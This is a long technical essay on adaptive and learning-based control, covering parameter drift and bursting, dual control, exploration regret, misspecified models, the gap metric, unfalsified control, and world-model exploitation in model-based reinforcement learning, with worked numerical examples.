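The system can rest where y = 1 and θ̂ = 1.5 + a. There the output is on target and the prediction error is zero, but the parameter estimate is wrong by a. The extra a in θ̂ makes up for the missing constant as long as y stays at 1.

To find out whether the system stays there, let p be a small deviation of y and q a small deviation of θ̂. To first order,

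p(t+1) = −ap − q

q(t+1) = −(a/11)p + (10/11)q.

The number 11 comes from the estimator, since 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 1/11. Solutions of this pair of equations grow or shrink by a factor z per step, where

z² − (10/11 − a)z − a = 0.

At a = 0.9, the two values of z are 0.953 and −0.944. Both have absolute values below 1, so deviations die out, though slowly. As a increases, the negative value falls to −1, where the equilibrium loses stability. Setting z = −1 in the equation gives 1 + 10/11 − 2a = 0, so this happens at a = 21/22, or about 0.955.

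Slower learning would hardly help, because it could raise this limit on a to at most 1. Even without learning, with θ̂ fixed at 1.5 + a, each step multiplies the output deviation by −a, so the loop is unstable for any a above 1. A larger setpoint does help, because the missing constant matters less when the signal is large. For a setpoint y₀, the parameter error is a/y₀.

Just past the limit, errors grow slowly at first. At a = 1 the deviation changes sign at every step and grows by 4.6%, so an error of one thousandth needs about 140 steps to reach one half. Starting with y at 1.5 and θ̂ at 2.5, however, the output takes only nine steps to reach −0.22 and one more to reach 2.23. This swing gives the estimator different data, because the constant a is now small compared with the variation in y. Between the sixth and the eleventh step θ̂ falls from 2.66 to 2.34, back on the stable side of 2.5.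 It then climbs again, and the next large swing comes at about step 21. Åström's own 2,000-step simulation of an unstable case shows repeated bursts. Åström attributes the local instability to the unmodeled part and the recovery to the regular dynamics, which dominate when the signals are large.

### Drift, burst and recovery

Praly (1988), in *Oscillatory Behaviour and Fixes in Adaptive Linear Control*, worked out the whole cycle for a similar plant, y(k+1) = ay(k) + u(k) + d, with a small constant disturbance d and a setpoint of zero. Let ψ be the controller's gain minus a. While |ψ| is below 1, the output rests near d/(1 + ψ), and ψ rises at every step by about

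d²/(1 + ψ)².

With d = 0.1, ψ takes roughly 230 steps to rise from 0 to 1. Once ψ exceeds 1, the output grows exponentially, the estimator sharply lowers ψ to below 1, and the drift starts again.

The drift follows almost the same law as in the reactor with a draught, but the reactor never recovered because its learning rule could only raise the gain. Praly's estimator uses a prediction error that can have either sign, so the data from a burst can push the parameter back. Whether a loop bursts or diverges permanently therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the plant. Praly conjectured that, from most starting points, the bursts eventually give way to a steady oscillation in which the output alternates between 0 and d. This oscillation is mild, although the bursts before it may be large.

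Noise can also cause bursts in another way. In an adaptive loop, sensor noise enters the parameters, so the plant behaves like a linear system with random coefficients. Åström analyses the simplest such system, a variable that decays at rate 1 while white noise acts on both that rate and the variable itself. It shows irregular bursts, and large values are far more common than under a normal distribution. If the noise in the rate has an intensity above 2, the variance is infinite even though the average still goes to zero, so an engineer who checked only the average would think the loop was well behaved.

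Recent learning methods have the same difficulty. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) tests a moving-horizon estimator, which fits a state and a parameter to a sliding window of recent data. While the input is uninformative, the parameter estimate diverges. When an informative input arrives, the wrong parameter makes the error in the state estimate grow, which the paper identifies as bursting.

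Neural networks have many more parameters that the data can leave untested. In one simulation in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026), a network with 25 parameters learns from another network whose parameters are known. The parameter error falls to 27% of its starting value in the directions that the data excite, but the total error stays near 80%. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (2026) reports a case where noise excites every direction, but some so weakly that the slowest part of the error takes about 78,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e. After 40,000 steps, the learned correction fits well near the origin, where the system spends most of its time, and poorly in the rarely visited regions where an upset would take it. Annaswamy and Fradkov expect a trained neural controller to be highly prone to bursting if the plant changes in an unforeseen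 way, and in 2021 they listed analyzing that case as an open problem.

### Probing and dual control

The obvious remedy is to keep shaking the plant. Praly adds a sine wave of amplitude r and frequency ω (in radians per step) to the input and finds that it prevents the bursts if

r² > d²(1 + cos ω).

For a slow sine wave, the amplitude has to exceed 1.4 times the disturbance, so the designer must know an upper limit on d. The plant then oscillates all the time, with forced oscillations replacing the spontaneous ones. Praly found that the loop settled faster but performed worse afterwards. In the formula, the required amplitude is smallest for fast probing and goes to zero as ω approaches half a cycle per step. But the formula applies to a plant with no neglected lags, and such lags distort fast signals the most.

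In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the general problem as dual control, which Åström sums up as control that is "probing as well as directing". An action affects both the plant now and how much the controller will know later, so the best action may give up some immediate performance to learn more.

Åström illustrates this with the plant y(t+1) = y(t) + bu(t) + noise, where b is unknown. The controller has an estimate b̂ with variance P. Certainty equivalence ignores the variance and applies u = −y/b̂. If the controller instead minimises the expected squared output at the next step, it applies

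u = −b̂y/(b̂² + P),

which engineers call cautious control. Let b̂ = 0.5, P = 1 and y = 1, and let the noise have variance 1. Certainty equivalence gives u = −2, and the data from that step reduce P to 0.2. Cautious control gives u = −0.4 and reduces P only to 0.86. The more uncertain the cautious controller is, the less it does and the less it learns. If b also drifts, P may grow faster than these small inputs can reduce it, and the controller may almost stop acting.

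A dual controller looks further ahead and accounts for how a larger input now improves later decisions. Åström and Anders Helmersson computed the best policy for this plant in 1986, which was feasible because the whole state of knowledge fits into two numbers. The policy contains an abrupt jump, so a small change in uncertainty can make the controller switch to probing. Larger problems need approximations because the controller has to predict how its own uncertainty will change as well as how the plant will move. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) states that exact solutions remain tractable only for relatively small problems.

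Some exact results exist for worst-case versions of the problem. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives the exact trade-off between exploring and exploiting for a class of systems with as many inputs as states. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) treats a plant whose dynamics are known except for the effect of its single input, which may be unknown even in sign. If the plant is unstable and the sign is unknown, no fixed linear controller can stabilise every case. Rantzer's controller adds a random component to its input only while the data are insufficient, then behaves like a certainty-equivalent controller. In a simulation of an unstable plant, it does nothing for three steps because exploring is not yet worthwhile, randomises its input for one step, and then quickly learns the input's effect.

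Rantzer proves that a weighted sum of squared states and inputs stays below γ² times the sum of squared disturbances. In the example, γ is 10 and the weight on the state is 0.1, so the bound allows the state to be about 30 times as large as the disturbances in root mean square. The bound also applies to a total, whereas an engineer who wants to keep a vessel from bursting needs a limit on the peak. A controller that probes at the wrong moment could exceed that peak limit while the weighted sum stayed low.

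The controller can also stop learning when the data are poor. It can compute the integral of φφᵀ over a recent window and update the parameters only if the smallest eigenvalue, which corresponds to the least-tested direction, exceeds a threshold. A dead zone works similarly by ignoring small errors. Freezing the parameters prevents drift, but it also keeps the controller from adapting if the plant changes during a quiet period. The next informative data may come from an upset, when the controller already needs the right parameters.

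### What exploration costs

Theorists have measured how much performance is lost to exploration in linear-quadratic control. The system follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise, where x is a list of state variables and u is a list of control inputs. The cost at each step is a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. If A and B are known, the best controller is a fixed feedback u = Kx. Regret is a learner's extra cost over T steps compared with that controller.

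Data can fail to identify the model even when noise keeps the state moving. If the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, then under the feedback u = Kx it becomes (A + BK)x plus noise, and even unlimited data reveal only the sum A + BK. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows what adding noise to the input contributes. The mean squared difference between a candidate model's predictions and those of the true model is at least the variance of the added noise times the squared error in B, plus a term that depends only on the error in A + BK. Without added noise, the first term is zero and the bound depends only on the error in A + BK.

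A rough calculation shows how much noise to add. If its variance at step t is 1/√t, the noise adds about 2√T to the total loss over T steps. Information about B accumulates at the same rate, so the squared error in B after t steps is about 1/(2√t). Errors in the controller add a loss proportional to this squared error, which sums to about √T. More noise would reduce this second loss but increase the first.

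According to *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025), the first regret bound for certainty equivalence with decaying exploration came in 2018 and grew as T^(2/3), and Mania and colleagues reduced it to √T in 2019. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no method can do better than √T in general when both A and B are unknown, though many researchers had hoped for regret that grows only as a power of log T. For any sufficiently regular plant, there are others nearby that look identical under its optimal controller but need different gains. A learner with low regret has to tell these plants apart, and it can do so only by departing from the optimal controller.

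*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) calls a change in the plant invisible if it leaves the closed loop under the optimal controller unchanged, so that data collected under that controller cannot reveal it. If no small invisible change affects the optimal gain, regret near a known starting model can grow as slowly as log T. If some invisible change does affect it, regret grows as √T.

Suppose a plant follows x(t+1) = 1.5x + u + noise, where x is the state and u is the input, with equal penalties on x² and u². The best gain is −1.09, which gives a closed-loop coefficient of 0.41. The plant x(t+1) = 2.59x + 2u + noise behaves identically under that gain, but its own best gain is −1.18, so the learner has to explore to find out which plant it has. Now suppose that u² carries no penalty. The best gain for a plant with coefficients a and b is then −a/b. The changes that the data can't reveal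 under this gain multiply a and b by the same factor, so the best gain stays the same. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) proves that in such cases regret grows no faster than the square of log T after a short initial phase of exploration, whose length grows only as log T.

These theorems guarantee less about safety than their rates may suggest, because regret is a sum of costs and sets no limit on the worst moment. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues also starts with a controller known to stabilise the plant, which somebody must supply before learning begins. It returns to that controller permanently if the state or the computed gain becomes too large, since a single destabilising estimate could otherwise dominate the expected cost. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* notes that earlier methods of this kind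 need either such a controller or very small initial errors, and avoids the requirement by using direct adaptive control.

### When the truth is outside the model class

All these results assume that some member of the model class is correct. If none is, more excitation makes the learner more certain of a wrong model, and which wrong model it finds depends on the excitation.

In Åström's example with a = 0.9, the settled loop has the right output but a parameter that is wrong by 0.9. If we replace the estimator with ordinary least squares and add a probing signal strong enough to halve that error, the output has to fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.95, nearly as large as the setpoint. Its average also moves from 1 to 1.31, because the wrong parameter had been compensating for the constant missing from the model. With the true θ of 1.5, the average output would be 1.9, so no estimate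 of θ can be correct and also give the right output. If the designer adds a constant term, the model can represent the true system, and the estimator can then find both θ and the constant with enough probing.

Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024) study this problem for linear-quadratic control in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*. Their learner assumes that the system matrices A and B are combinations of a few known matrices, but the real system is slightly outside that family. The regret bound contains a term that grows in proportion to the run length T, and they call it unavoidable unless the learner also adapts the family. The term remains even though their algorithm never stops exploring in the general case. The term's coefficient shrinks as the family gets closer to the truth, so a small and slightly wrong family can still be a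 good choice for a short run, where having few parameters to learn matters more.

Probing at frequencies where the model is wrong can do harm. Suppose the real plant is y′ = −y + u with two extra lags of 0.1 in the input, and the designer fits the model y′ + cy = bu to its response to one sine wave. A sine wave counts as two frequencies, which is sufficient excitation for two unknowns, and the fit is exact. The designer again wants y′ = −(y − r). Without the lags, the plant already behaves this way, so the right feedback gain is zero.

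| Probing frequency (radians per unit of time) | Fitted c | Fitted b | Resulting feedback gain | Real closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.4 | Stable |
| 5 | −4.5 | 1.05 | 5.2 | Stable |
| 10 | −100 | 5 | 20.2 | Barely stable |
| 12 | 122 | −4.2 | 29 | Unstable |

The real loop is stable for positive gains up to 24.2. A slow sine wave gives a usable model, but one at 12 radians per unit of time gives a model with the wrong sign for b, and the resulting controller destabilises the plant. The prediction error is zero in every row, so the designer cannot detect the problem from the fit.

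The same thing happened in the Rohrs run with a command of 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. The command was rich enough by the counting rule, because its constant and sinusoid together count as three frequencies and the controller adjusted only two gains. But most of its energy was at a frequency that the model did not describe.

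## When changing the controller makes a good model bad

Engineers usually collect data under one controller, fit a model to them and use the model to design a different controller. A good fit shows that the model describes how the plant behaved under the old controller, but the new controller may depend on behaviour that never appeared under the old one.

### One model, two gains

Anderson illustrates this with the model 1/(s + 1) and the plant 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)), which has a small lag that the model omits. When the input to each rises by one unit, the two outputs never differ by more than 8% of their final value. When each is instead controlled by the feedback u = k(r − y), where r is the setpoint and k = 1, the largest difference is about 13% of the final value. Most engineers would still call the model good.

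With k = 100, the loop containing the model is 100/(s + 101), which settles smoothly within about 0.04 units of time. The loop containing the plant is

1000/(s² + 11s + 1010).

For a denominator of the form s² + 2ζωs + ω², the damping ratio is ζ. The output doesn't oscillate when ζ is 1 or above, and it oscillates forever when ζ is 0. Here ζ is 0.17, so the output overshoots its final value by 58% and keeps oscillating for about 0.7 units of time.

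A line of algebra explains the change. If P is the plant, M the model and C the controller, the real closed loop differs from the predicted one by

(P − M) × C/((1 + PC)(1 + MC)).

The error P − M does not depend on the controller. At 31.8 radians per unit of time, the frequency at which the real loop rings, its size is only 0.03. The factor that multiplies it is about 1 when k = 1 and about 91 when k = 100, so the product grows from about 0.03 to about 2.7.

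A model that is poor in open loop can also be good under feedback. Under a constant input, the output of 1/(s + 1) settles, while the output of 1/s grows without bound. With a feedback gain of k = 100, the two closed loops are 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 100), which are practically indistinguishable.

### Repeated identification and redesign

The obvious remedy is to collect new data under the new controller, refit the model and redesign the controller, but this can make the real loop worse even when each round meets the criterion used in that round. Landau and colleagues describe the procedure as an alternation, because the designer cannot optimise the model and the controller at the same time.

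With a second lag of 0.1, Anderson's plant is the plant from the earlier probing example, where the loop is unstable for gains above 24.2. The designer again fits the model y′ + cy = bu exactly to the plant's response to one sine wave, but now wants the closed loop to be y′ = −10(y − r), which requires a gain of (10 − c)/b. After each redesign, the designer refits the model at the frequency where the new loop rings.

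| Round | Test frequency | Fitted c | Fitted b | New gain | Damping ratio of the real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | 0.83 | 0.83 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 8.0 | −22 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 9.8 | −80 | 4.2 | 22 | 0.02 |

All three models predict that the loop will not oscillate. Further rounds would bring the gain ever closer to 24.2. A designer who asks in round 2 for a loop two and a half times as fast already exceeds that value, with a gain of 26.4, and the real loop is unstable.

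Stricter models have the same weakness. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) uses models whose predicted range contains every recorded measurement. Stability in such a model does not carry over to the real robot, because a destabilised loop excites dynamics that were absent from the earlier data. The proposed procedure therefore keeps several models with different numbers of internal variables, drops those that become infeasible as test data arrive, and stops when new data no longer change the model or the controller.

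### Changing the controller in small steps

To decide whether a change of controller is safe, engineers need a measure of distance that reflects behaviour under feedback. The gap metric is such a measure. In the version due to Glenn Vinnicombe, the distance between two plants with one input and one output is

δ(P₁, P₂) = the maximum over all frequencies of |P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)),

provided that a condition on their unstable poles holds, and 1 otherwise. The matching stability margin of a stable loop is

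b(P, C) = the minimum over all frequencies of |1 + PC| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |C|²)).

If a controller C stabilises the model P₁, and δ(P₁, P₂) is smaller than the margin b(P₁, C), then C also stabilises P₂. For Anderson's pair, δ is 0.085. The margin is 0.71 at gain 1 but only 0.01 at gain 100, so this condition guarantees that the first controller stabilises P₂ but not that the second does.

The formulas are symmetric in plant and controller, so an engineer can safely replace C₁ with C₂ if δ(C₁, C₂) is smaller than b(P, C₁). For the plant with two lags, the margin at gain 1 is 0.63, so a single step can go to any gain up to about 9.6. At gain 9 the margin is only 0.047, and the next step can go only to about 15. The steps keep shrinking, and none can take the gain past 24.2.

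The margin is a property of the current loop, so the engineer can estimate it from experiments on that loop without relying on a model of the next one. But the margin is defined as a minimum over all frequencies, and an experiment covers only some of them.

In *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, Anderson and Gevers (1998) proposed limiting controller adjustments in this way to address three difficulties: models are almost never exact, nobody can know in advance whether a given objective is practical for an unknown plant, and signals may become extremely large before the learning converges. A recent method, *UQ-ACE* (2026), looks for the smallest change to the current controller that meets the performance requirements, and screens each candidate with a data-based stability test.

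Anderson and co-workers had already developed a related method in the early 1990s, which they called windsurfing because a beginner on a board first makes slow corrections and attempts faster ones with experience. The designer starts with a cautious controller that responds only to slow changes, then makes the loop slightly faster and compares the real response with the predicted one. If they agree, the designer widens the bandwidth again. If they don't, the designer refits the model to data from the current loop, and stops if refitting can't restore the agreement.

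With the model 1/(s + 1) and the two-lag plant, neither the predicted loop nor the real one overshoots at gain 1. At gain 3, the real loop overshoots by 8%, while the model still predicts no overshoot. The designer therefore discovers the missing lags while the gain is only an eighth of the limit, because the effect of the lags grows gradually with gain. A plant with a sharp resonance just above the tested bandwidth could go from matching the model well to being unstable after a single increase in gain.

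### Switching among several models

Small steps are too slow if the plant changes suddenly, for example when an aircraft loses part of a control surface. Multiple-model control instead uses a bank of models, each with a controller designed in advance. All the models run in parallel on the same measurements, and a supervisor connects the controller for the model with the smallest recent prediction error. The supervisor switches again only after a minimum time, or only when another model has a clearly smaller error, because rapid switching can destabilise a plant even when every controller in the bank would stabilise it alone.

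The gap metric helps determine how many models the bank needs, because every plant in the assumed range should lie close enough to some model for that model's controller to stabilise it. This is again an assumption about the model class, though a grid of quite different plants can cover more than a single model with adjustable parameters can.

The supervisor still evaluates the models on data gathered under the current controller. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, warn that the new controller may suit the chosen model but destabilise the real plant, most likely when the new controller differs greatly from the old one. In 2001, Anderson and other colleagues had proposed combining the bank with a limit on how much a single switch may change the controller, which gives up some of the speed that made switching attractive.

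### Unfalsified control

In 1997 Safonov and Tsao proposed to dispense with plant models altogether. Their unfalsified control tests candidate controllers directly against the recorded inputs u and outputs y. For each controller C, it calculates the setpoint that would have produced exactly this record if C had been connected all along:

r̃ = u/C + y.

This is the fictitious reference. A common choice of cost is the largest value so far of

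(‖u‖² + ‖r̃ − y‖²) / (‖r̃‖² + α),

where ‖u‖² is the area under the square of u and α is a positive constant. The algorithm switches when another candidate's cost is clearly lower than that of the connected controller. Its supporters wrote that it needs no "prior assumption on the plant", which could be of any order, stable or unstable, linear or nonlinear. They did require at least one candidate to stabilise it.

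Dehghani and colleagues tested the algorithm on the plant 1/(s − 1) with two candidate gains, 2 and 0.5. Gain 2 gives y′ = −y + 2r, which is stable, and gain 0.5 gives y′ = 0.5y + 0.5r, which is unstable. The simulation started with gain 2 connected and a setpoint of sin t, and the algorithm could switch controllers every five seconds. It switched to the unstable gain of 0.5 at the first opportunity.

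Once the start-up effects have faded, and if α is negligible, the data recorded under gain 2 give a cost of 5 for gain 2 and 2 for gain 0.5. The cost for gain 0.5 is lower because that controller would have needed a much larger setpoint to produce the same signals, and a larger setpoint lowers the cost. Dehghani and colleagues prove that a destabilising controller's cost can stay bounded forever as long as nobody connects it.

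After the switch, the signals grow until the bad controller's cost exceeds the recorded cost of the good one. When the plant started at zero, this took five seconds and the input reached about 4. When it started at 10, this took 20 seconds and the input reached 7,483. When it started at 120, this took 35 seconds and the input reached 1.2 million. The cost is a running maximum, so a large initial deviation raises the good controller's recorded cost, and the bad controller's cost takes longer to exceed it.

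The algorithm eventually returned to the good controller, so these runs do not contradict its convergence theorem. But the theorem gives no single limit, valid for all starting conditions, on the time spent with a destabilising controller. Dehghani and colleagues add that other methods without prior knowledge of the plant may do no better. They also point out that a designer could hardly know whether the set contains a stabilising controller without knowing something about the plant.

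### Planning in a learned world model

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that scores each step. If trials on the real system are slow or dangerous, engineers can learn a world model from recorded data and train the policy on the model's predicted sequences of steps, called rollouts. Each policy update changes the controller, and training makes thousands of updates.

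Training also favours errors that make a plan look better than it is. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth zero, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the plan that looks best has an average estimated value of 2.5. With 10,000 plans, it is 3.9, so a more thorough search overestimates its chosen plan by more. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze model that wrongly lets an agent pass through a wall. An agent trained to reach the goal quickly will find that wall, because the false route is shorter.

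This is called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in reality. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that exploitation is practically unavoidable if the policies can vary continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and cases where all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not prevent exploitation.

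The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the difference in value may be tiny. A companion theorem limits its size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to what happens next. Future rewards count less by a factor γ per step, so the policy effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Model and reality cannot contradict each other by more than ε in both directions if this horizon is at most

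½(1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001 it is 101, so planning about ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The formula is the best possible without further assumptions. In practice, δ is hard to establish because it has to hold even for states and actions that the data never covered, and a low test error on recorded data doesn't show that. Safety filters that use a world model to veto actions have the same problem.

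Errors also compound, because a rollout feeds each prediction into the next. Suppose the model adds an error of e at every step, and the closed loop multiplies the accumulated error by a. After h steps the total error is e(1 + a + … + aʰ⁻¹). With a = 0.9 it never exceeds 10e, but with a = 1.1 it is more than 1,100e after 50 steps. Since a depends on the policy, a model that is accurate enough to predict a steady walk may be useless for predicting a stumble.

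Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how prediction errors compound in models of a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, using about six million simulated steps. They compared a model trained on 8-step predictions with one trained on 32-step predictions. The 8-step model had the lower error in a 32-step test, at 0.27 standard deviations against 0.31. Over 160 steps it had the higher error, at 0.46 against 0.43, and in a sample rollout the robot it simulated had collapsed by step 96. A developer who relied on the shorter test would have picked the worse model for long rollouts.

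### Penalties, short rollouts and fresh data

According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several remedies for these errors have proved useful, but none eliminates them. A common one is the uncertainty penalty. The designer trains several networks on the same data, uses their disagreement u as a measure of uncertainty, and replaces the reward r with r − λu. The 2020 method MOPO came with a proof that the penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the real return. The proof assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's true error, but disagreement between networks does not guarantee this.

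In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) varied λ for the ANYmal D robot. They recorded six million steps of an expert walking policy, trained a model with five prediction networks on a shared base, and then trained new policies entirely inside that model. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed on the true dynamics, where the robot collided with things or could not walk at all. The robot walked well at λ = 1, but stood still or barely moved at 2 or more. In a separate test, a policy trained on about one hour of data from the physical robot worked on that robot.

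Policies that failed also scored well in imagination, so imagined reward could not have guided the choice of λ. Choosing it required testing the policies on the true dynamics. When Zymla and colleagues rebuilt the set-up, the gap between imagined and simulated reward again shrank as λ grew. When they tested the world model that Li and colleagues had released, it predicted their own ANYmal D data no better than a constant guess at the average, though they did not establish why.

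Disagreement between the networks reveals only the errors they do not share. If someone fitted five first-order models to slow data from Anderson's plant, all five would make nearly the same prediction for gain 100, and all would be wrong. The penalty is useful because neural networks' predictions often diverge outside their data, but they are not guaranteed to.

Another remedy, made popular by a 2019 method called MBPO, is to start each rollout from a recorded state and stop after a few steps, before the errors have grown. The policy then needs an estimate of the reward after that point, which is also learned and is often too high for actions missing from the data. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that this overestimation can do more damage than compounding model errors. They used 100 models,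 no penalty, and a rule that ends a rollout when the models disagree by more than a threshold. The average score on twelve simulated walking tasks was 80.1 with the most permissive threshold, which let many rollouts run for 64 to 512 steps, but only 22.5 with the strictest, which made rollouts shorter.

Penalties can still help. A small one nearly doubled the score on one task, from 54.2 to 105.8, and left the average almost unchanged. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. A team that cannot run such tests safely could not count on the same performance.

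Short predictions work better if the planner measures the real state and plans again at every step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this, and its predicted and actual rewards differed little on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. Frequent measurement corrects the starting point of each prediction, so errors have less time to build up, but it does not fix a model that is wrong about the next few steps.

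Engineers can also keep refitting the world model as the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states a changed policy visits. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, tested refitting on robot-arm tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. They trained a video world model on 1,500 trajectories from the initial policy, improved the policy inside it, collected 1,000 more trajectories with the improved policy, and refitted the model before training further. Average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains its world model once, reached 50.9% with the same total of 2,500 trajectories. On the suite with the longest tasks, WMPO brought no gain, while WoVR raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%.

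Refitting accounts for only part of that difference, because WoVR also has a better video model and starts some rollouts close to the critical moments of a task. Results can also improve with a fixed model if training gives less weight to suspect rollouts. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses this approach and beats WMPO by 6.9 percentage points on three LIBERO suites. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead repair the model using judgments about which of two imagined rollouts is more realistic. In small mazes, 1,600 such judgments, targeted where the model's predictions were least certain, raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%.

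Varied data can make a model valid for many policies. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a world model on data from a robot playing with objects on its own, then used it to predict the success of a range of other policies. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88 across these policies, with 20 real trials per policy. But the test used policies supplied by others. Training a policy to score well in the model would favor behavior that exploits the model's remaining errors, so the correlation might not hold for such a policy.

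## How adaptive control was repaired and what the repairs assume

After the Rohrs counterexample, researchers repaired adaptive controllers but kept their basic design. Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the repairs into two families. The first leaves the learning rule alone and relies on commands varied enough to keep the parameters from drifting. The second changes the rule so that the parameters stay bounded even when the data are poor.

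We can test the changed rules on the reactor with a = 1, a constant disturbance d = 0.5, and two small lags in its heating and cooling. The original rule, k′ = y², raised the gain k past the stability limit of 16.2 after six and a half months.

| Repair | Learning rule for the reactor (y positive) | Setting that keeps k below 16.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | k′ = y² − sk | s above 0.00007 |
| e-modification | k′ = y² − syk | s above 0.002 |
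| Dead zone | k′ = y² while y exceeds y₀, otherwise 0 | y₀ above 0.033 |
| Projection | k′ = y² until k reaches a cap | Cap below 16.2 |
| Normalisation | k′ = y²/(1 + y²) | None |
| Slow adaptation | k′ = gy² with a small g | None |

### Leakage and e-modification

Leakage, or sigma-modification, makes the gain decay at a rate s unless errors keep raising it. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, where a penalty keeps a model's weights small.

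The drift now stops where y² = sk. Since the temperature rests at y = d/(k − 1), this happens when

k(k − 1)² = d²/s.

With s = 0.001, the gain stops near 7 and the temperature rests 0.08 degrees above target. With s = 0.01, the gain stops at 3.6 and the deviation is 0.19 degrees, so stronger leakage makes the control less accurate. If s is below about 0.00007, the gain passes 16.2 and the loop becomes unstable. A larger disturbance can also destabilize the loop, and s = 0.001 is safe only while d stays below 1.9. To choose s, the designer therefore needs to know something about both the disturbance and the neglected lags.

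Leakage also does harm when there is no disturbance. The temperature cannot settle at its target, because the gain would then decay below a and the reactor would become unstable. The only stable resting points are at k = a and y² = sa, where the temperature is 0.03 degrees from target if s = 0.001.

The reactor may also have a temperature burst on the way there. Suppose an upset leaves k at 4 and no further upsets follow. The gain falls below 1 after about 1,400 hours, and any remaining deviation starts to grow. Bursts are rarer but larger in a quieter plant. If noise has kept the deviation above a millionth of a degree, it reaches about 0.14 degrees some 150 hours later, before learning restores the gain. Without noise, the burst comes after 3,900 hours and reaches 0.9 degrees.

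The e-modification multiplies the leak by the size of the error, so the leak stops when the error is zero. Without a disturbance, the reactor's temperature then goes to zero from almost every starting point. With the disturbance, the gain k stops drifting when k(k − 1) = d/s, which is at 7.6 for s = 0.01. The safe range for s still depends on d and on the lags.

Another way to remove the residual error is to let the leakage fade over time. *Practical prescribed-time prescribed performance control with asymptotic convergence* (2026) proves that the tracking error then goes to zero even with persistent unmodeled dynamics. The result is semi-global, so the designer can cover any chosen range of starting points but has to choose the settings to suit that range. Fading leakage would not be enough for the reactor's simple rule, because the drift would resume as s went to zero.

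### Dead zones and projection

A dead zone switches learning off while the error is small, since a disturbance alone could cause a small error. If learning stops whenever the error is below 0.05 degrees, the gain stops growing at 11, after about 1,300 hours. With a threshold of 0.03 degrees, the gain would grow to 17.7, which is past the stability limit. The 0.05-degree threshold also fails if the disturbance exceeds 0.76.

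Praly found a similar condition for the sampled plant whose controller drifts and bursts. The dead zone eliminates the bursts only if it is at least as wide as the disturbance d. If it is narrower than d/2, the parameter always drifts to the edge of stability. With a wide enough zone, Praly expects the output to settle between d/2 and the width of the zone. The final error may therefore be smaller or larger than without the repair, depending on where the system started.

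Without a disturbance, the dead zone lets the reactor's temperature go to zero. But the gain still cannot fall, so every large upset raises it permanently. If learning starts from k = 0 with the temperature 15 degrees off target, the formula for the reactor without lags gives a final gain of 16, and the lags push it higher. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) describes a dead zone alone as only locally robust, because it works for limited starting errors and disturbances. The same paper notes that projection needs a known bound on the parameters and that leakage is the only one of these rule changes that does not. That advantage applies to the proof of boundedness, but in the reactor with lags, a safe s still depended on the gain limit.

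Projection keeps the parameters inside a set that the designer chooses in advance, usually by smoothly slowing their change near the edge. With a cap of 12, the reactor's gain drifts up to 12 and stays there, with the temperature 0.045 degrees above target. The cap has no effect until the gain nears it, so projection doesn't worsen performance in the ideal case if the useful gains lie inside the set.

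The cap has to be high enough to control the plant and low enough that the neglected lags don't make the system unstable. Hussain and colleagues give exact conditions for a first-order plant with two unmodeled poles, and they reproduce the limit of 16.2 for the reactor with a = 1. If the designer knows only that a is at most 3 and wants the response y′ = −y, the cap must be above 4 and below 9.8, the stability limit at a = 3. As the upper bound on a increases, the minimum cap rises and the stability limit falls. They meet when the bound is about 4.7, and beyond that no cap satisfies both requirements.

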